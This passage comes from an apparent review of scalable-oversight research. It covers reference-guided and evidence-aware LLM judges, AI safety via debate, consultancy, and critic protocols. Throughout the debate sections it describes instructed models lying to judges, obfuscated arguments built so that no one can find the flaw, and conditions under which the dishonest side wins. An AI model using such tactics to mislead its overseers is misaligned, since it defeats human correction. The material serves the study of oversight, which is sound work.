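The human-written references worked better mostly because they were correct. References written by GPT-4o worked almost as well once people had confirmed that they were correct. An overseer can have a model draft the keys and pay experts only to check them.

Shi and colleagues tested references on tasks with no single right answer. Eleven open models judged pairs of responses to general requests, including creative and summarisation tasks, and the researchers counted how often each model chose the response people had preferred. GPT-4o, which was stronger than the judges, wrote most of the references.

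| | Basic instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 72.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o reference | 74.0% | 79.1% |

The reference and the detailed instructions had a much larger effect together than either had alone. Under the detailed instructions, the judge had to check facts against the reference, assess how closely each response matched its quality, and discourage content that went beyond it. That last instruction is risky if the reference is incomplete.

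Weak judges gained the most from having a reference. Mistral 7B rose from 47.0% to 69.6%, though detailed instructions alone had already raised it to 61.2%. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. With a reference, the judges also agreed with one another 81.4% of the time, up from 76.6%. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a mistake in a shared reference can mislead every judge.

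The benefit carried over to training. Shi and colleagues had two models judge pairs of their own responses and trained them on the verdicts. Models that had judged with references scored 2 to 6 points higher on two standard tests than those that had judged without. The gains were clearest in coding and mathematics and less consistent on creative tasks.

### Hiding the source evidence

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho varied what a judge saw while keeping the model and its other instructions the same. When three judges assessed whether documents supported claims, their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Showing any of the judges the documents affected accuracy far more than replacing the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.8, which cost 10 to 17 times as much.

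Withholding the evidence can make a judge too harsh. When asked to find factual errors in news summaries without seeing the articles, Gemini flagged 93% of the erroneous sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. Leaving a sentence unflagged counts as approving it, so the true positive rate (the share of correct sentences approved) was only 0.20. Access to the article helped mainly by reducing the share of correct sentences flagged to 31%, though Gemini also flagged slightly fewer of the erroneous ones than before.

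The judge must also be able to use the evidence. On long documents, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it had the source. Kumar and colleagues suspect that comparing meanings distracted the judge from mistakes in a language it read less well. An earlier study that Gain and colleagues cite also found that model judges of translation sometimes did worse with the source. For translation, it may be safer to have one judge check the meaning against the source and another check the language.

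The judge rarely needs the whole source. For answers that an assistant had based on retrieved passages, the three sentences nearest each claim made up 11% of the source. Given only those sentences, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but made slightly more false accusations. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false accusations from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and it found almost as many errors as before.

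The judge made more false accusations when given irrelevant evidence than when given none. It averaged 20.9 per error-free answer with passages that belonged to a different question, 12.4 with no passages, and 7.5 with the right ones. An overseer who automates the search for evidence should therefore check that the search finds the right passages before trusting the judge's complaints.

### When the reference competes with the evidence

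Many test sets come with a reference for each task, so the judge can be shown both the reference and the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on the news summaries and later on the factual questions. The table gives Gemini's balanced accuracy.

| What the judge saw besides the text under review | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 0.565 | 0.645 |
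| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the summaries, 54% of the judge's complaints pointed to a real error when it saw neither the article nor a correct reference. The share was 74% with the article alone but only 58% with both, so adding the reference removed 82% of the gain. With both, the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, as if it were relying more on the reference than on the article.

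This is because the tasks allow different numbers of correct answers. When a question has only one, a response that contradicts a correct key is wrong. But an article can have several faithful summaries. Suppose an article reports that engineers closed a bridge after finding cracks, and that repairs will cost £2 million. The reference summary mentions the cracks, while the summary under review mentions the cost. Both are faithful, but a judge that doesn't find the cost in the reference may call it an invention.

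The contrast in the table is somewhat inflated because correct responses in the question set repeat the reference almost word for word, which makes them easy to approve when the judge has the reference. Catching false answers is a fairer test, and the reference had a smaller advantage there, 88% against 85% for the background text. The summary results depend on a small model that matched each complaint to a marked error, but the conditions ranked in the same order under a stricter matching rule.

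Gain and colleagues found that the translation metric COMET was similarly imbalanced, with more sensitivity to the reference than to the source in 99.54% of their examples. An overseer therefore can't assume that a judge uses the source just because it is in the input. A quick test is to swap in the wrong source and check whether the verdicts change.

References helped Shi and colleagues' judges on open-ended tasks, including summaries, perhaps because those judges only had to choose between two responses. If both responses differ from the reference in harmless ways, the judge penalises both and can still choose the better one. Gemini had to decide whether each sentence was an error, so any harmless difference could lead it to mark a correct sentence as an error. This difference between the tasks would reconcile the results, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of judgment on the same summaries.

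### Acting on a blinded judge's complaints

A wrong verdict does more damage when a model acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had two models answer requests with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit or a set format. Gemini, acting as the judge, listed faults in each response. The model that wrote the response then revised it, and the program counted how many requirements the revision met. The blinded judge saw the response without the request. For comparison, the researchers also told the models to revise without a list of faults. They repeated the experiment on the factual questions, where the blinded judge saw the question but not the background text, and on arithmetic problems, where it saw only the worked solution.

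| | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from the blinded judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with the missing material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Accurate report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Revising the responses to address the blinded judge's complaints fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that had already been met. In 185 of these cases, the judge had wrongly complained about that requirement. The other 146 were side effects of edits that addressed other complaints. In a smaller run with three rounds of complaints, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%.

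The direction of this result is unsurprising, because a judge that has never seen a request can hardly tell whether a response follows it. In a later, more realistic variant, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the requirements on format and length, as if the developer had put those in a hidden system prompt. Its complaints still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. The same could happen in a product whose quality checker never receives the developer's instructions.

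Telling the models only to revise did the most damage in arithmetic, where it made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check whether it complied, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a sum. The comparison is also uneven, because the models revised every solution when told only to revise, but left a solution alone if the judge found no fault. A blinded judge can look safer just because it triggers fewer revisions.

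Showing the judge the missing material removed most of the harm but didn't guarantee a benefit. On the first task, Gemini's informed complaints did no better than a plain request to revise, within the margin of error. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead, informed complaints raised scores on all three tasks by 6 to 16 percentage points, while blinded complaints again lowered all three. Giving the model only a score from 1 to 5 was less useful than telling it only to revise, since a score doesn't show what to fix.

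Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the experiments they covered. Of the 81 they tested, 49 missed the threshold set in advance, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The failures include nearly every attempt to predict from information theory which individual answers the judge would get wrong. The predicted harm from the summary references and from the blinded complaints on the first task did occur. The researchers stored the predictions privately, without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot verify that they came before the experiments. An overseer can reasonably rely on the broad contrasts, which are large and mostly repeated, but the exact percentages will probably not carry over to other tasks.

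### Choosing what to show

The table below applies these results and the earlier ones on anchoring and proof grading to four common tasks. It omits earlier scores because an overseer should normally withhold them in all four. The advice on proofs is the least certain, since no experiment has tested that exact combination.

| Task | Show the judge | Withhold | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer questions | A key that someone has checked or, failing that, the source evidence | Unchecked keys and the judge's own earlier answer | A response that contradicts a correct key is wrong, but a false key makes the judge reject correct responses. |
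| Open-ended text based on a source | The passages nearest each claim, with a request to cite one for every complaint | The reference text, while the judge checks facts | A faithful text can include things the reference leaves out. A separate judge can use the reference to compare overall quality. |
| Proofs | The problem, the full proof, and a marking scheme or a worked solution presented as one possible route | The key's final answer, while the judge grades the reasoning | Graders without such material gave weak proofs too many points, and a correct result can hide a faulty step. |
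| Instruction following | Every requirement, including any in a system prompt, and the results of any automatic checks | A reference response, while the judge checks individual requirements | A judge that can't see the requirements complains about text that meets them, and a reference may show only one way of meeting them. |

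## Debate before a judge who cannot see the evidence

An overseer can't always show the judge the source evidence. It may run to millions of words, or contain records the judge isn't allowed to read. Debate is an attempt to solve this problem by having two models that have seen the evidence argue before a judge who hasn't.

### The game and its payoffs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It goes like this:

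1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the debater who "said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

A single model can play both sides, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

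The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a simplified version, each debater either tells the truth or tells the best lie available, and a liar beats a truthful opponent with probability *p*. Two truthful debaters each win half the time. A debater who switches to lying wins with probability *p*, and so gains nothing if *p* is at most one half. Mutual honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. If *p* is below one half, telling the truth is also the best reply to a liar, so mutual lying is not an equilibrium.

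For *p* to stay low, the judge must usually rule correctly on the last claim in dispute. The truthful debater must be able to find the flaw in a lie and explain it in the remaining turns, so the two debaters need roughly equal skill. The evidence they reveal must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

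Training also has to reach the honest equilibrium and stay near it. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Because *p* differs from question to question, a judge who is right in 85% of debates may still face some questions on which the lie usually wins, and the game trains the model to lie on those questions.

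### Following a disagreement to a single page

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many failed tests a 400-page inspection log records. Alice says 212, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has no time to read the log.

Alice must now give separate counts for the first 200 pages and the last 200, such as 120 and 92. The judge checks that they add up to 212. If 212 is the wrong total, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob has to say which. Alice splits that half the same way, and Bob again picks the part he disputes. After nine splits they are arguing about one page. Alice says it records three failed tests, Bob says it doesn't, and the judge opens the log at that page and counts.

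If Alice's total was right, she can give correct counts at every step and Bob will never find an error. If it was wrong, Bob, who has read the log, can trace the error to a single page. So as long as both debaters play well, the judge can rule on the whole log by checking some addition and reading one page. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below a very large number, and there the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

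"AI Safety via Debate" also proves that a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. Without a debate, the same judge can check a proposed solution to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. PSPACE includes NP and is believed to be much larger. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

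"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, where winning meant defeating all nine possible lies. In those debates, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won on only 74.4% of images. An overseer should therefore make debaters commit to an answer before they argue.

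### The hidden-passage experiments

Most questions can't be divided into parts as neatly as a counting problem can. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on questions of interpretation from QuALITY, the set of story questions that Bowman and colleagues had also used. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but never the story. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer. In every turn they could reveal up to 250 characters of the text, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Because the stories were science fiction, the judge could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

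The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. They assigned the expert an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as experts and judges. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

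The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts. It quoted little, repeated quotes it had already used, and lied badly. When GPT-4 argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it was defending a wrong answer and 74% if it was defending a right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced better debates with a later version, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, they generated 16 arguments and had a model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. A tool checked every quote against the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies. In the last column, the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

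| Debaters or consultant | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed just over 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no information about the story and one with the full text.

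The most hopeful finding is that as Khan and colleagues selected harder for persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates, though less accurate in consultancies. In debates, the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. An overseer can select for persuasiveness without knowing the right answer, so this is a way to improve verdicts on questions whose answers nobody can check. But picking the best of 16 arguments puts far less pressure on a model than training does, and these models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

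The result also depended on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Some of the judges' mistakes look easy to prevent. In a third of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or straight after changing their mind, which left no chance for a rebuttal. A rule could require one more round in both cases. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so better debaters might help.

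The judges' confidence was also informative. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. But judges in the human debates who claimed at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, so a judge's stated confidence should not be read as the probability that the verdict is correct.

### Why a random consultant is a weak baseline

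Michael and colleagues made the consultant wrong half the time to give the judge even odds at the start, as in debate, and to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model learns to say what sounds true.

But debate's win over this consultant is weak evidence that argument between opponents helps the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that it shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear one side that is wrong half the time. A tougher comparison would give the judge two consultants, one for each answer, who never reply to each other. If debate still did better, the advantage would come from the rebuttals.

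Deciding by coin toss whether an expert is honest is also a poor model of an AI system in use. In the human consultancies, judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest experts, and their overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% with honest ones. If the experts had been honest nine times in ten and the judges had treated them the same way, accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly above the figure for debate. Whether debate beats consulting a single model therefore depends on how often that model would mislead the judge, which the overseer usually doesn't know.

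Open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, is closer to ordinary use. But its accuracy mostly reflects how often the model is right and honest, which can change with the next model.

### How much a protocol favours the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would have the overseer measure something else: how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

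$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If $p_{\text{true}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{false}}$ is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A negative ASD would mean that the judge is more likely to believe a model when it lies than when it tells the truth.

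The paper illustrates the problem with judge accuracy by imagining a judge who believes whatever the model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the judge would assign probability 1 to the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the ASD is 0. The judge provides no oversight, because the model would lose nothing by lying.

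When two copies of a model debate by speaking at the same time, ASD and accuracy are equivalent. Swapping the sides does not change the transcript, so $p_{\text{false}} = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$.

The equivalence does not hold exactly for consultancy, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say, but the older experiments are better than that suggests. When a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, the judge's accuracy is the balanced accuracy from the first section, where "approves" now means that the judge sides with the consultant. On any one question, the average probability that the judge gives to the correct answer is above one half exactly when the ASD is positive. Accuracy is badly misleading mainly when the model chooses its own side, because a judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can then score well by agreeing with a truthful model.

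Their own trial was small, with 100 school mathematics questions that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could read in full. Some of the stronger models also had a calculator. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than either leaving the judge alone with the question or showing it a single argument with no conversation. They suspect that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. As in all these experiments, the models lied because someone told them to, and a model that had learned to lie in training might do it better.

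### When the judge can check a few facts

In an experiment from April 2026, letting the judge check a few claims against the source often made the verdicts worse, even though such checks ought to help if debate depends on verified evidence.

The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, and then generated 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, could read the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It read the finished transcript and could send a fixed number of the debaters' claims to a checker, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The checker was told to answer "yes" if the text supported the claim, "no" if it contradicted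 the claim, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 debates) |
| 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

With a single check, the 70B judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 28 on the same 318 transcripts, which is hard to attribute to chance. The 8B judge's rose from 59 to 68, which could well be chance. The perfect score with twenty checks is weak evidence, since a judge with a 1.9% error rate would judge 39 debates without an error nearly half the time.

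The researcher read the debates that the judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two kinds of failure. In one, the judge picked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker wrongly rejected it. For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the checker answered "no", which counted against the honest side. In the other, the judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, the checker confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for that debater's whole case.

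A better checker would help the 70B judge much more than the 8B judge. The checker's mistakes caused about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. Even if a perfect checker had prevented all of these, the judge would still have reached about 15 wrong verdicts with one check, compared with 6 with none. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors involved claims that were true but irrelevant, which a perfect checker would also have confirmed.

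In the inspection-log debate, the judge never has to decide what to check, because the debaters' disagreement shows which page to check. In this experiment, the judge chose which claims to check after the debate had ended, so neither side could object that a claim was irrelevant or that the checker had misread the text. The experiment didn't test a more promising design, in which the debaters name a claim that would settle the question, the checker checks it, and both sides reply to the result.

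The 1.9% figure also calls for some caution. A judge that knew nothing about these continents sided with the truth 98% of the time with only the arguments to go on, which is better than people did with verified quotes from real stories. The experiment didn't test how the judge would do if it saw only the question and the two answers, so the wrong answers may have looked wrong even without the arguments.

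### Judges with beliefs of their own

A judge of an invented story has no prior opinion to defend, but people often have one on real questions, and confirmation bias could keep them from accepting the better argument.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges in each started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The debaters' advantage was what they already knew, rather than access to a hidden passage.

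People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant, who was assigned the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate improved accuracy, but the final figure is not much above the 50% expected from guessing and is far below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-passage experiments. The false beliefs may explain part of the difference. The lack of a text to quote from may explain more, because the judge must choose between two confident accounts with nothing to check them against.

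Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. An overseer with several judges should therefore have them vote separately.

Debate helped model judges much less than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already knows most of the answers has more correct answers that a persuasive case for the wrong one could change. An overseer who plans to replace human judges with a model should first measure that model's accuracy before and after debate, rather than rely on results from people.

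These experiments used only prompts to set the debaters against each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters by having a model argue against itself on questions about a passage hidden from the judge, and this made the judge more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also trained its debaters, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to label answers for training, but in both cases the judge could read the whole problem.

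### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could refute a false count of the inspection log because he could find the page where the count went wrong. A dishonest debater can try to build an argument whose faulty step nobody can find. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it arose unprompted in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with an example about prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.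 Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows that, but he can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, he disputes a true claim and loses. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten and he has to guess again.

The liar's chance of winning, *p*, is now close to 1, although both debaters know the truth. Here Bob could avoid losing by showing the judge the fast test, if the rules let him make a separate argument. He can't do that when his reason for doubt is something the judge can't check, such as long experience of similar arguments.

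Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each possible answer, and Alice earns something if a random draw from those probabilities matches hers.
2. Alice breaks the argument into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
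4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that subclaim down in turn.
5. At the last level, the judge rules on a claim simple enough to check.

At each level, if Alice correctly named the direction of Bob's error, she gains an amount that increases with the size of the error, and Bob loses the same amount.

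With the false prime, Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is any better than he does. Whichever range she picks probably doesn't contain it, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if she divides the range again, his next estimates will be off by about one point. She earns almost nothing from the confusion she created, and she gives up the reward she could have had for telling the truth and agreeing with Bob's first estimate.

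The guarantee for honest provers needs two assumptions. One is that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, so that she really does know why her answer is right. The other is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

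$$\Pr(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 subclaims fails is much more fragile. Its ρ is 100, because a 1% chance that each subclaim is wrong can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

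The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where *d* is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/256, compared with a largest possible reward of 1 in the final round. Even a fairly robust argument may therefore give training only a weak signal.

Neither assumption is needed to stop a dishonest prover. Bob can keep Alice's average gains low even when her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw, using computing effort comparable to hers. This average is over many questions, so she may still get away with a lie on some of them. Bob's effort also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so Alice is allowed to offer only a few at a time. The theorem also assumes that the judge's final rulings are correct, so the protocol doesn't help a judge who can't check even the last small claim.

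In the terms of the first section, the protocol gives up some of the true positive rate to keep the false positive rate down. It will reject correct arguments that are too fragile, because it can't tell them from obfuscated ones. That tradeoff is sensible when deciding whether to run unfamiliar code, but it is a serious drawback for long proofs, where a single bad step invalidates the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model defending its code should supply overlapping tests, so that its case doesn't depend on any one of them.

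The theory is not yet settled. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability with conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability. The theory's assumptions also did not hold in a separate 2026 project that trained language models under the protocol. An overseer can still use the central idea in an ordinary debate by letting a debater say "I can't find the mistake, but I put this at 20%" and treating such doubt as a reason to withhold approval.

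## Adding a critic when the judge sees the problem but not the key

In the hidden-passage experiments, a debater could help the judge just by quoting the right line of the story. A judge grading a program can usually read the task and all of the code, but doesn't know whether the program works. The debaters have no evidence that the judge can't see, so they can help only by pointing out something the judge could check but hasn't, such as an input that makes the program fail.

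A judge that sees the whole problem can also often reach the right verdict without help, and a misleading argument can lead it to abandon that verdict.

### Less help than with hidden passages

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations on nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article relevant to the answer. In five others, covering subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth set included images, which everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in the debates, and up to four models judged each set.

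Three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone when the article was hidden from them. On the text questions with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly improved. Gemini 1.0 Pro's result could have been chance, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate without the debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so their arguments could add little.

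Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. In consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

The researchers then read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had ruled wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case. Better debaters may not fix this. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate when the story was hidden from the judge, but *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* found that this didn't carry over to mathematics, where the debaters' advantage was in reasoning.

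### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, dropped the rule that someone must argue for the other side. Their experiments, which they report more fully in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, go like this:

1. A model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it is correct, and explains why.
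3. The proposer and critic exchange two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything and rules the solution correct or incorrect.

The researchers compared this with three simpler arrangements, in which the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy), or the solution with only the critic's opening statement.

The paper covers 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The researchers later added olympiad mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for spotting correct and incorrect solutions.

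| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
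| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On programs and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. It made no detectable difference for the other two, although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points. Giving the judge a second consultant, with its own solution and defence, didn't close the gap for the larger Qwen pair, so the benefit didn't come only from having more text.

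Adding a critic improved on consultancy mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Claude. Judges still approved nearly as many correct solutions, or slightly more. For the Qwen pair, this raised the probability that an approved program was correct from about 81% to 89%.

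When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected about a third of the correct grids, perhaps because it could solve few of these puzzles. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, it approved almost all of the correct grids, but its false positive rate rose from about 41% to 49%. An overseer who wants a critic to catch wrong answers should therefore check both error rates, even when the overall score has improved.

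The rebuttals added nothing measurable. For the three pairs that benefited from the critic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three rounds. For the Claude pair, stopping after the critic's opening statement cut the estimated cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which neither experiment tested.

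In mathematics, debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, so debate won five of the eight comparisons overall. But the gpt-oss judge did about as well with the solution alone (0.750) as with a debate (0.746). Consultancy had lowered the judge's performance, and adding the critic only restored it. The solution alone is the better baseline for an overseer, who doesn't have to let the proposer argue for its solution.

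Mathematics is also an awkward test of criticism. In pilot debates, some solutions reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic who rightly objects to such a step may lead the judge to reject an answer that the key marks as correct.

### When the criticism is worth having

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of repeating it.

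Debate helped in three of the paper's five critic-judge pairs, the only three in which the critic was clearly better than the judge at checking solutions. On the paper's counts, the critic's advantage in those pairs was about 12 to 20 points of macro-F1. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at checking, or only marginally better. In all five pairs, the critic's model solved more problems than the judge's and was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so these strengths alone weren't enough for debate to help.

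One programming problem shows how a good critique works. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, found that they worked, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that no such tree exists because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

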